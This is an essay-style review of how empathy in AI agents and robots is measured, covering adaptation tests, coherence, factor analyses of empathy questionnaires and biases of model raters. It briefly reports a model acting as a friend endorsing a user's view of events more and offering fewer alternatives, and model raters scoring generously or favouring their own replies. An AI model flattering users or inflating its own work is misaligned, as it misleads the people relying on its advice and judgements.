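A high average across 1,000 varied scenarios is some evidence of adaptation, since a fixed habit is unlikely to suit them all. But a decent average could come from either a bland response that suits everyone moderately well or a real but clumsy attempt to adapt.

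### One scene, three people

A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the person. Suppose three people each come home from the hospital, sit down on the stairs and tell the robot that their father didn't recognise them today. Maya likes to talk things through, Tom wants to be alone when he is upset, and Rosa copes by doing something practical. A robot that uses this information sits with Maya and asks about the visit. It dims the light for Tom and leaves. It brings Rosa a pen and paper and offers to help her list questions for the ward.

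Researchers can measure how much a robot changes its behaviour by using EmpathyAgent's overlap formula to compare the robot's responses with each other instead of with a reference answer. Change is 1 minus the average overlap. A robot that responds to everybody by bringing water and turning on the radio has a change of 0. The three responses above have no actions in common, so their change is 1.

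A large change isn't necessarily a good one. To check whether the changes suit the three people, a rater can score every response as if the robot had given it to each of them. The scores below are invented.

| Response the robot chose for | Scored for Maya | Scored for Tom | Scored for Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Tom | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Rosa | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The responses average 8 for the people they were meant for and 4 for the other two. The difference is the gain from adapting:

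$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $s_{ij}$ is the score that the response chosen for person $i$ would get if the robot gave it to person $j$. The next table compares this robot with two others. The mixed-up robot uses the same three responses but gives Rosa's to Maya, Maya's to Tom and Tom's to Rosa. For the rigid robot, suppose water and the radio would score 6 for Maya, 4 for Tom and 5 for Rosa.

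| Robot | Change | Average score for the intended person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed-up | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Rigid | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The mixed-up robot varies its behaviour as much as the adaptive one but treats people worse than the rigid one does. The subtraction also removes some rater bias. If a rater favours long responses, or is lenient towards responses to Tom, the extra points raise both averages equally. The gain should still appear alongside the average score, because a robot could be unkind to everyone and have a positive gain.

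### Could EmpathyAgent be used this way?

EmpathyAgent already has most of what this test needs, because it pairs every film with every character. However, each pair has its own stories, so the situation changes along with the character. Researchers could keep the film and the remark and swap only the character's background, because the model being tested isn't given the story. This would require remarks that anyone might make, such as the librarian's "Should I call them now?", which a brash estate agent could just as easily ask.

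The swap would test the robot, whereas EMPA's experiment with reversed priorities tested only the judge because it kept the replies fixed. Raters would still have to consider the robot's speech, because a robot with so few permitted actions might adapt mostly through what it said, which action overlap would not measure.

In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) used a similar design. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had all just learned that a relative had dementia, and four models, including GPT-4.1 itself, each advised them. The people differed in personality, resilience, ways of coping and reactance (the tendency to resist being told what to do). Two of the profiles also had a twin that differed only in gender or only in age. These twins are a useful control because a model that responds very differently to a profile and its twin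 may be relying on a stereotype.

The team also checked whether the simulated people behaved according to their profiles. Four model raters that weren't given the profiles estimated each simulated person's traits from the conversation. Their estimates correlated with the profiles at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the researchers removed the psychological details from GPT-4.1's instructions. Without this check, an agent might seem rigid only because the simulated people all sounded alike.

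Some traits were hard to detect. For reactance, the ICC was only 0.49 for a single rater, though it rose to 0.79 for the average of four. An agent needs to notice reactance before giving advice, so a fair test should either state the trait in the profile or let the character show it plainly.

### What do the low scores mean?

GPT-4o scored 4.50 for adaptability in its plans and 6.19 in its actions. Each score is about 0.9 points below the model's corresponding average for the dimensions that depend on a rater's judgement.

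Chen and colleagues' examples may have contributed to GPT-4o's low adaptability score on the action task. Both correct answers in the task's instructions include water, and one includes the radio, so a model that copies them habitually can lose points under the rubric. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the planning task's examples use coffee, books, bread and a compliment, and GPT-4o's adaptability score was just as far below its average there.

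Ye and colleagues' EmoHarbor study offers better evidence because it scores "adaptive strategy", meaning whether the agent chooses a kind of support that suits the user's current needs. In the study, 50 people talked to language models about a real problem and then rated their own conversations. Four model raters scored the same 183 conversations, first from the text alone and later with the user's profile and a simulation of the user's thoughts. The table shows how strongly the model raters' scores correlated with the users'.

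| Model rater | Adaptive strategy, text alone | Adaptive strategy, with profile and thoughts | Consistency, text alone | Consistency, with profile and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Information about the user helped models a lot in scoring adaptive strategy but hardly at all in scoring consistency, probably because a contradiction can be seen in the text alone but a poor match between the support and the person often can't. Ye and colleagues give the example of telling someone not to be too hard on themselves after a failed presentation. A resilient person may find that encouraging, but a perfectionist may feel that it belittles their sense of responsibility. Even with the extra information, the correlations for adaptive strategy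 never exceeded 0.46, so a model's score is only a rough guide to what the user would say.

All 20 models that Ye and colleagues tested with simulated users scored higher for consistency than for adaptive strategy. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 scored 4.41 for consistency and 3.66 for adaptive strategy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.86 and 3.67. SoulChat2.0, trained specifically on empathetic conversations, scored 3.04 and 1.11. The judge may have been more lenient about consistency. But the models differed far more on adaptive strategy, so that score is more useful for telling them apart.

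The main difficulty seems to be getting a model to use facts about a user, rather than supplying them. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created requests for support based on the histories of real chatbot users. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to summarise what it knew about the user before answering, or gave it the three most relevant memories. Both methods slightly lowered its scores. Training it with a separate set of criteria for each user raised its average from 2.86 to 3.58 out of 5, according to a judge that hadn't provided the training scores.

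### The same comfort for everyone

If the low scores reflect real rigidity, it should be visible in what models write. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* looked for it by labelling ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling and giving advice. It found that most model replies followed the same sequence. They paraphrase the problem and validate the feeling, give advice or information, add some encouragement and then return to advice.

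| Who wrote the replies | Share that fit the sequence |
|---|---|
| **101 posts, used to find the sequence** | |
| Three language models | 83–90% |
| People with a background in psychology | 40% |
| **1,000 new posts** | |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 60% |
| Reddit users | 6% |

The 6% figure for Reddit users exaggerates the contrast. About two thirds of them mentioned their own experience, and a reply that opens that way can't fit the sequence. People with a background in psychology are a fairer comparison, and they still followed the sequence about half as often as the models.

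A reply that follows the sequence can also suit the reader perfectly. Rosa might welcome a paraphrase, some validation and then practical advice. The models seem rigid because they rarely did anything else. In the first set, at most 11% of any model's replies asked a question, although asking is the obvious way to find out what someone needs.

Fonseca and colleagues also found little difference among their four advisers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Medium, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. As far as the researchers could tell, all four were equally good at calming the simulated people, and they made the same mistakes. They wrote at length, talked more than they listened and began solving the problem before they had explored it. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that seven simulated people are too few to show whether this harmed some kinds of people more than others.

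### "I'm sorry to hear that"

Readers liked the formulaic replies, and a rater who sees only one of them has no reason to object. In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 empathetic dialogue systems and illustrated the problem with an imaginary program that answers good news with "I'm happy to hear that" and bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that". Developers usually show raters single exchanges, so each reply would seem kind, relevant and fluent. If different raters judged different exchanges, none would notice that the program had only two replies.

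Some real systems weren't much better. Lee and colleagues gave nine of them the same 5,255 prompts and wrote a program to count the different replies. The program repeatedly finds the phrase with the highest product of length and frequency and replaces it with a placeholder, which reveals the templates behind the replies. For example, "I am so sorry" has four words, so it scores 12 if it occurs three times. People had written 5,201 different replies to these prompts, while the system CEM produced 795. Newer systems weren't consistently more varied. MIME, from 2020, produced 4,719 different replies, and SEEK, from 2022, produced 1,009.

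These were small models that predate today's chatbots, which seldom repeat themselves word for word. Their repetition is more often in what a message does. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measure it with what they call stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one message appears again in the next:

$$\text{stickiness}(T) = P(T \text{ in this message} \mid T \text{ in the previous message})$$

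Suppose an agent gives advice in the first, second and fourth of five messages. Only the first of those is immediately followed by another message with advice, so the stickiness of advice is 1/3.

Across all ten tactics, stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A standard measure of similarity in meaning showed no difference between people (0.87) and the models (0.86). Models often use more tactics per message, which makes some reuse likely by chance, so Zhan and colleagues also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous message lacked it. Whether the previous message contained the tactic made little difference for people but a large difference for the models. Users were less willing to return to agents with higher stickiness, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The three models are now several generations old, and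 newer ones may repeat themselves less.

Researchers need to rate whole conversations to detect this kind of repetition and find out whether an agent is tedious. A person on the stairs will notice if the robot says "that must be hard" for the third time that evening. She can't know that it says the same thing to everyone else, and she may not care if it helps her. To find out whether the agent adapts, researchers need to compare what it says to different people, as Lee and colleagues did when they counted repetition.

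The test conversation also has to include the agent's own earlier messages. Lee and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues tested systems by showing them a human supporter's earlier messages and asking for the next one. This gives every system the same prompts, but it doesn't test how a system follows up on what it has said itself. Ye and colleagues let conversations run for up to 15 turns. When they tracked one model, Doubao-Pro, its score for avoiding repetition fell markedly as the conversations went on.

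### What has to fit together?

Coherence covers at least three different things, and much of the checking doesn't need a rater.

| What should be consistent | Example of a failure | What a program could check | What needs a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | The robot promises quiet and switches on the radio | Whether it has done what it says it has done | Whether the action serves the stated purpose |
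| The parts of one response | It tells the librarian that there is no rush, then urges her to call at once | Repeated or opposite actions, such as opening and closing the fridge | Whether the statements contradict each other |
| Successive responses in a conversation | It hears that the father is in hospital and later suggests inviting him to lunch | Repeated sentences, or talking during an agreed hour of quiet | Whether a change of approach has a good reason |

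EmpathyAgent's rubric covers words and actions, and the parts of one response. Chen and colleagues say coherence also includes whether the robot's understanding is "consistent over time", but the score can't reflect this because their robot responds only once.

They already use a script to check whether actions are permitted, and a slightly longer one could check much more. For example, in the preferred response to the tired nurse, the robot tells her "Here is some water" while she is resting on the sofa, but its chosen action puts the water on the bedroom table. A script could compare her location with the water's.

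A script could also have caught a contradiction in the benchmark's instructions. They list fetching a book and putting it on the bedroom table as a permitted action, but also include a warning that it isn't permitted. The preferred response to the librarian includes this action, so a model that followed the warning would lose overlap points.

### Can an unkind robot be coherent?

Suppose the robot tells the woman on the stairs, "Your father is not my concern. I am going to finish the dishwasher", and does. It deserves full marks for coherence, because its words are consistent with each other and with its actions, but none for empathy. In the RoPE questionnaire, the item closest to coherence is filler. Lee and colleagues regard fluency and relevance as unrelated to empathy, though developers routinely rate them alongside it.

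A measure of empathy should arguably include some coherence. If a robot tells a user to "take all the time you need" and then starts vacuuming around her feet, the kind words become worthless. If it forgets what she said about her father five minutes ago, she will reasonably conclude that it wasn't listening. Because avoiding such failures doesn't make a robot empathetic, it is best to treat coherence as a precondition and only deduct points for incoherence.

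Zheng and colleagues use this approach in training. They combine three empathy scores into $r_{\text{emp}}$ and score general quality, including coherence and relevance, separately as $R_{\text{bys}}$. The total is

$$r = r_{\text{emp}} + 0.5\,(R_{\text{bys}} - 1)$$

If $R_{\text{bys}}$ runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly coherent reply gains nothing and a completely incoherent one loses half a point. EmpathyAgent instead averages coherence with the other dimensions, so the unkind robot could score 0 on all six dimensions that concern the person, score 10 for coherence and for legality, and average 2.5. Leaving coherence out would raise GPT-4o's average for actions by less than 0.01, though it would matter more for a robot that was competent but cold.

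### Adaptation or inconsistency?

Adaptability and coherence can conflict. Suppose the woman asks for quiet and ten minutes later starts talking about her father. A rater could mark the robot down for staying silent, because it failed to adapt, or for sitting down to listen, because it was inconsistent. Whether a change in behaviour is good depends on whether anything relevant has changed.

| | The robot responds in the same way | The robot responds differently |
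|---|---|---|
| **Nothing relevant has changed** | Consistency | Inconsistency, or harmless variety |
| **The person or situation has changed** | Rigidity, unless the response still suits | Adaptation, if the new response suits |

Researchers can separate these cases by running each scene several times. They repeat it exactly to see how much the robot varies by chance, then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the person's name, and then something that should, such as whether the person likes to talk. If the robot's actions change by 0.5 on average between identical runs and by 0.6 between Maya and Tom, very little of the 0.6 is adaptation. Chen and colleagues tested models with the random element of text generation turned off, so identical runs would hardly vary, but a robot in a home may well be less predictable.

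Rewarding variety for its own sake can be harmful. Zhan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. When they rewarded it for empathy and for using different tactics from its previous message, stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42 and its overall empathy score rose from 3.75 to 4.67 out of 5. When they instead rewarded it for using many tactics within each message, stickiness rose to 0.86 and the overall score fell to 3.49. The model also began talking about itself, and its self-centredness score rose from 1.08 to 4.23. Low stickiness isn't always better, because a grieving person may want the same quiet reassurance for an hour.

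An agent can be both adaptive and consistent if it follows a stable rule that takes the person into account. For example, Arzate Cruz and colleagues programmed the robot Haru to respond empathically only when the speaker seems to be looking for empathy. Haru classified 166 of 308 remarks this way. Its tone changes from one remark to the next, but the rule stays the same, so a rater who knows the rule can check whether Haru follows it. Arzate Cruz and colleagues have not yet tested whether users like the result.

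A robot can reasonably adapt its tone to its role and listener, but it shouldn't change the facts. Chi and colleagues found that a model instructed to act as a friend endorsed the user's view of events more and offered fewer alternative views, while one instructed to act as a therapist did the reverse. The robot can pass on bad news from the doctors gently to Maya and briefly to Tom, as long as the news itself is the same. A test with paired characters should therefore include a few facts that the robot has to keep the same for everyone, and deduct points if it changes them to please someone.

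## Are the dimensions separate, or one impression scored several times?

Suppose a rater likes the robot on the stairs because of its first words, "That must have hurt", and so gives it 8 out of 10 for emotional communication, adaptability and coherence, without checking whether the dishwasher stayed off. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a common definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes", and traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike. A halo can also be negative, as when one clumsy remark lowers every score.

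If halos are common, eight scores may contain little more information than one. Suppose every pair of the eight correlates at $r$. The best single combination of them then captures this share of their total variation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + 7r}{8}$$

When $r$ is 0.9, one number captures 91% of the variation and the other seven add little. When $r$ is 0.3, one number captures only 39%, so the separate scores are worth reading.

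### A better model or a halo?

A high correlation can have causes other than a halo effect. Two rubrics may measure nearly the same thing, since comforting someone (emotion regulation) is also a way of showing that you care about their feelings (emotional communication). This may be why the experts' answers overlapped heavily on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, which led Kumar and colleagues to doubt that the separate questions were useful. Some robots may also actually be better on every dimension.

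GPT-4o scored higher than LLaVA on every dimension of EmpathyAgent. A halo effect would produce that result, but so would a generally better model, and GPT-4o also saw more of each film. GPT-4o also scored higher on legality, which a script checks, so a halo effect cannot explain that difference. The averages of two models also cannot show how closely two dimensions are related. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any two dimensions on which the models differ will correlate perfectly.

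The useful correlations between scores are those across many responses from the same model. If GPT-4o's most helpful responses are nearly always its most coherent too, the two scores may reflect one impression.

### Finding groups in a table of correlations

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain why answers to some questions rise and fall together. The table shows invented correlations between the answers that several hundred people might give to four questions about a robot.

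| Invented correlations | Comforted me | Cared how I felt | Knew what I needed | Knew what I was trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforted me | 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Cared how I felt | 0.81 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Knew what I needed | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Knew what I was trying to do | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1 |

The first two questions correlate strongly with each other, and so do the last two, which suggests two factors. A question's loading is how strongly it reflects its factor. If every loading is 0.9, two questions on the same factor should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as they do here. Questions on different factors correlate at 0.27. This should equal the same product multiplied by the correlation between the factors, which must therefore be 0.27/0.81 = 0.33. People who felt comforted were only a little more likely to think that the robot knew what they needed.

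If the 0.27s were 0.77s, the factors would correlate at 0.95, and a second score would add very little. The two scores would lack discriminant validity (evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other things).

Researchers usually begin with exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of related items in people's answers. They then use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same groups fit answers from new people.

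### Ten statements about a machine

Designers often decide on the dimensions of empathy in advance. Hitos-García and colleagues describe one questionnaire with four and a model for autonomous systems with eight. By contrast, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, let users' answers determine the groups. They worked with 30 experts and used 22 scenarios:

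1. They interviewed 18 experts and turned the interviews into 100 statements about empathic systems.
2. Eight more experts rated how relevant each statement was. A focus group that included the last four experts then discussed the survivors, which left 38 statements.
3. They gave 324 people one of 18 scenarios, such as waiting anxiously at the doctor's with a comforting robot or a plain information kiosk. Participants rated the system by moving sliders from 0 to 100. Exploratory analysis found two factors, and the team kept the 12 statements with the strongest loadings.
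4. A further 396 people, in three samples, watched one of four new animated scenarios. The team dropped two more statements because the model fitted better without them.

Six of the remaining ten statements measure emotional responsiveness. They cover whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathised, showed interest and helped the user cope with an emotional situation. The other four measure understanding and trust. Three cover whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and one is about whether the user trusted it.

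The two-factor model fitted the second sample, of 100 people, very well. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.08, was 0.034. Its CFI and TLI, measures of fit that are ideally 1, were 0.996 and 0.994. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 for emotional responsiveness, 0.87 for understanding and trust, and 0.96 for all ten statements. When 51 people repeated the ratings 12 weeks later, the ICC was 0.96 for emotional responsiveness and 0.80 for understanding and trust.

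PETS is much better tested than RoPE, but its two factors correlate at 0.84, so they are not very distinct. Schmidmaier and colleagues tested discriminant validity only against questionnaires about other things, such as usability and trust in automation. For those comparisons, they wanted the upper limit of the correlation's confidence interval to be below 0.75, a criterion the two PETS factors would fail if compared with each other.

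The scenarios probably inflated the 0.84 correlation. Schmidmaier and colleagues wrote the empathic systems to understand, express emotion and give support all at once, while the plain systems mostly did their tasks. The empathic systems scored 2.65 standard deviations higher on emotional responsiveness and 1.12 higher on understanding and trust. Those gaps alone would make the two scores correlate at about 0.39, even if they were unrelated within each kind of scenario. This explains only part of the overlap. Some of the rest may come from people's tendency to agree with whatever they read, since all ten statements are positive.

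### The app that understood but didn't sympathise

The four systems' scores show why two factors can still be useful. Schmidmaier and colleagues' averages for understanding and trust don't add up to their totals, apparently because someone divided the sum of four answers by six. The table shows those averages multiplied by 1.5, which reproduces the totals almost exactly.

| System in the animation | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust, corrected | PETS total |
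|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot for a board game | 76 | 75 | 76 |
| Plain app for the same game | 18 | 56 | 33 |
| Empathic assistant for office work | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Plain office software | 11 | 24 | 16 |

The game app scored close to the empathic office assistant on understanding and trust, but 43 points lower on emotional responsiveness. A single impression scored several times would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

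PETS doesn't support scoring emotion regulation separately. In the exploratory analysis, the statement about helping the user cope loaded on emotional responsiveness at 0.78, so users evidently didn't treat coping support as separate from sympathy. But a factor needs several related questions to emerge, and the experts had removed "The system mitigated my sadness" and "The system reduced my frustration" before users rated the statements. The participants were also imagining themselves in someone else's situation, so they had little distress for the system to relieve.

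The experts removed "The system was personalized to me" at the same stage. PETS therefore can't show whether users would treat adaptability as separate.

### Do the two factors hold up?

The same two factors appear in translations of the scale. Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, found them in the German version. For the Chinese version, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title, compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 who had used the English original. They also tested whether a single factor would fit the data as well.

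| | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the factors | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Drop in CFI with a single factor | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Rise in RMSEA with a single factor | 0.069 | 0.011 |

Two factors fitted significantly better than one in both languages, but the advantage was very small in Chinese. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest reading the Chinese subscales as closely related aspects of a common impression. The contrast between scenarios doesn't explain why the subscales correlated more strongly in the Chinese sample, because the contrast was smaller there, with much more generous ratings of the plain systems. Whether two scores are worth reporting may therefore depend on the respondents as well as the statements.

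*Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (Lin, Dinner and colleagues, 2025) presents a related questionnaire that measures rapport, the feeling of mutual understanding and connection between a person and a robot. To build it, the team had 288 people watch a short video of a person with a robot and rate how much each of 27 qualities was present. The ratings again formed two factors, which the team named connection (including "empathy", "warmth" and "friendliness") and coordination (including "attentiveness", "focus" and "smooth flow").

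Lin and colleagues dropped "understanding" and "trust" because each loaded on both factors, although these qualities make up the second factor in PETS. The wording may explain the difference. A robot that "understood my goals" has grasped a task, while "understanding" by itself can also mean sympathy. In both questionnaires, people could distinguish a machine's warmth from how well it follows what is going on. This gives some support for scoring coherence separately from emotional communication, but neither study found anything like seven separate qualities.

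### Does a separate prompt for each dimension help?

These results concern human raters, and a model might separate the dimensions better or worse. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 kinds of change to a text, each aimed at a particular aspect of its quality, and found that the models of the time confused criteria with one another.

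One possible remedy is to ask for each score in a separate prompt. When a model gives all its scores in one answer, it can make later scores consistent with earlier ones. Telling it to keep its judgements independent may not be enough to prevent this. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of models that compare pairs of responses, the joint prompt said that one judgement should not influence another, but GPT-4o still did clearly worse than when it judged each criterion separately.

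The best direct evidence comes from marking essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo as the correlation remaining between an essay's sub-scores after statistically adjusting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. Six cheaper models scored five competencies in Portuguese exam essays, first all in one call and then in a separate call for each. Halo fell in five of the six models, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned study, so it needs repeating.

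Human raters also show halo, the tendency for one overall impression to influence several scores. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli measured halo at 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters and at a median of 0.19 for the models. On another set, the figures were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the models. These figures depend heavily on how halo is calculated, and Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

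Separate prompts may make less difference to accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent low-cost models with classifiers that give scores without written reasoning, using material that people had already rated, including chatbot conversations. The main conclusions were the same whether the three models saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. This is consistent with Sunkavalli's result, because accuracy on each criterion can stay the same while the errors become less alike. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that separate requests raise the cost by much less than the number of criteria would suggest.

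None of these prompting experiments measured halo in empathy ratings. Separate prompts would probably reduce it there too, but some would remain, since the model reads the same warm reply each time and can form the same impression again. Separate prompts also can't help when two rubrics describe the same quality.

### What would justify eight scores?

A benchmark should publish the correlations between its dimensions across individual responses, calculated separately for each model tested. Low correlations would not be enough, because random errors also make scores look unrelated. If researchers know how reliable each score is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

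$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Unreliable scores can make two dimensions look more separate than they are. Suppose adaptability and individual understanding correlate at 0.60, and each has a reliability of 0.65. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92, so the two are almost the same. A benchmark's results therefore also need to include the reliability of every dimension, which an average such as EmpathyAgent's ICC of 0.75 doesn't show.

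With those figures, researchers can test whether several factors fit new responses better than one does, and by how much. They also need to know whether changing one part of a response changes only the relevant scores. Hu and colleagues' method would work well for this test. Researchers could take the response in which the robot brings the librarian water and a book, keep the robot's words, and have it fetch a roll of toilet paper instead of the book. The coherence and helpfulness scores should drop, while the emotional communication score should hardly change. If all the scores fall together, the rater is judging the response as a whole.

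Finally, each score should predict something that the overall average doesn't. For example, a model's adaptability score should match people's adaptability ratings better than the model's overall average does. Otherwise, the benchmark could drop the adaptability score without losing information.

### When an average misleads

An average is a fair summary if the dimensions are nearly the same, because averaging then mostly removes noise, but it is misleading if they differ. A reader who saw only the game app's total of 33 might think it was poor all round, when its users mostly felt understood and found it lacking only in sympathy. Its developers would need to improve its manner, but not its understanding of the game. An average can also hide a serious failure, as when a robot comforts the woman on the stairs beautifully but keeps talking after she has asked for quiet.

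The weights in an average are often accidental. Emotional responsiveness counts for 60% of a PETS total because six of the ten statements kept in the final scale belong to it. Lin and colleagues instead give their two factors equal weight, although one has 12 items and the other six. Neither weighting reflects how much each quality matters to users.

Overlapping dimensions distort the weights further. Suppose five of EmpathyAgent's seven judged dimensions reflected a general impression of warmth, but adaptability did not. A robot that seemed one point warmer would gain five sevenths of a point on the average of the seven. One that gained a point for adaptability by learning to leave Tom alone when he was upset would raise its average by only one seventh.

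## What systematic errors do model raters make?

Suppose a model rater gives "That must have hurt" 8 out of 10, and gives it 7 when asked again. This is random error, and averaging many runs removes most of it. If the rater gives every reply a point more than people would, the extra point is there in every run and survives the averaging. This is bias. For a rater whose scores are on average $b$ points too high and vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average of $m$ runs is

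$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If $b$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the typical error is 1.41 points for one run and still 1.005 points for the average of a hundred runs.

If a model rater scores every response too high or too low by the same amount, the ranking of responses doesn't change, but a fixed pass mark becomes unreliable. Biases that depend on a response's length, style or author can also change the ranking. Averaging scores from several models helps only if their biases differ, and in Kumar and colleagues' study the models shared a bias on dismissive replies.

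### Generous scores

All four model raters in Badawi and colleagues' study scored chatbots' empathy higher than the human experts did. One likely cause is that developers train chat models on human approval, which favours encouraging answers, including high marks. Vague scales probably add to the problem. For example, EmpathyAgent's rater instructions define a higher score as better performance but don't describe what a 5 or an 8 looks like.

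If a model rater's bias is constant, researchers can measure it on a sample with human ratings and subtract it from the model's scores. This fails near the top of the scale. If the model gives 5 out of 5 both to replies that people score 4 and to replies that people score 5, subtraction can't separate the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues wrote several rules into EMPA to keep its judge from scoring too generously. They instruct the judge that negative scores are the norm, and that it must compare a reply with the description of every level before choosing one. The judge must also support any score other than zero with a quote from the reply and a reason based on the character's profile. It scores progress and harm separately, so a reply that shows understanding of Lin but lectures her gets credit for the understanding and a penalty for the lecturing.

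Zhang and colleagues did not test these rules separately. Their appendix cites a reliability analysis in the main text, but there isn't one. On one component of the leaderboard score, which runs from 0 for heavy penalties to 100 for none, Qwen 3 8B got 5.0 and Claude 4.6 Opus got 98.9. The judge evidently penalises a weak model, but negative scores were uncommon for Claude. Either Claude rarely made mistakes or the rule had little effect on how the judge scored fluent replies. Human ratings of Claude's replies could show which explanation is right.

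### Long and ornate replies

A longer reply can score higher because it has more chances to include something the rubric rewards. Ornate language can also raise the score, because it resembles the emotional language that raters look for. If the robot told the woman on the stairs, "Your grief is a river, and I will stand on its bank until the water is calm", a rater might give the reply a high score, even though she would probably find it odd.

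Under the "substance over surface" rule in EMPA's rubric, the judge must deduct points on all three dimensions for piled-up metaphors, literary flourishes, long descriptions of the agent's own gestures, and rhetoric that doesn't address the situation. On the affective dimension, the judge deducts fewer points for a first stock phrase than for repeated ones.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides a rough test of this rule. They replaced 98 replies with gushing sympathy, slogans or jargon, then scored the originals and the replacements in three ways.

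| How they scored the replies | Replacements that scored lower than the original |
|---|---|
| Full EMPA score | 81.6% |
| Rubric, with a plain weighted sum of the points | 85.9% |
| No rubric | 25.5% |

The rubric alone caught the showy replies about as often as the full score did, so EMPA's vector calculation doesn't explain its resistance to them. The last row is harder to interpret because the paper's table labels it as a language model judging directly without a rubric, while the text describes the same figures as a measure of how strong a reply is, regardless of direction. If the table is right, an unaided model preferred the showy version about 70% of the time and the rubric corrected most of that bias. If the text is right, the experiment had no unaided judge, so the size of the original bias is unknown.

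The test was also one-sided because the same team wrote the rules and the bad replies, and every replacement deserved to lose points. A judge that marked down all metaphors would therefore have passed easily. Researchers should also include replies with an apt metaphor or a good reason to be long, and check that the judge does not mark them down.

Conversation length can also distort a cumulative score. One component of EMPA's score adds up points across exchanges, and Seed 2.0 has the highest total of the 16 models, at 134 against 122 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that Seed's conversations lasted about 15 exchanges and Claude's about 8. Zhang and colleagues compensate with another component that divides by the number of exchanges, on which Claude scored 139 and Seed 56.

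### A model's own work

A model may overrate its own replies because the same tendencies shape its writing and its ratings. If it tends to comfort people by paraphrasing their problem, it is likely to rate a paraphrase as comforting. It may also overrate replies from a related model or from a model trained on its output. Researchers call the last case preference leakage.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work and could increase it. This bias could be larger when models rate empathy than in other tasks, because there is no correct answer to check a reply against, or smaller, because models comfort people in such similar ways.

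The usual remedy is to use a rater from a different company, or several raters, and to leave out each rater's scores for related models. This removes favouritism towards related models but not biases that all the raters share. If all the large models learned from similar text that a good reply paraphrases what the user said, validates their feelings and gives advice, a panel of them will overrate replies that do so, whoever wrote them.

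### Going round in circles

EmpathyAgent relied on closely related OpenAI models at almost every stage.

| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the scenarios and the characters' remarks | GPT-4-turbo |
| Choosing the more empathic of two responses | GPT-4o, after seeing five examples labelled by people |
| Taking the test | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4-vision and GPT-3.5, along with LLaVA, Qwen and Llama 3 |
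| Scoring responses by rubric | GPT-4-turbo |
| Comparing the trained Llama 3 with GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o, with the same five examples, and ten people |

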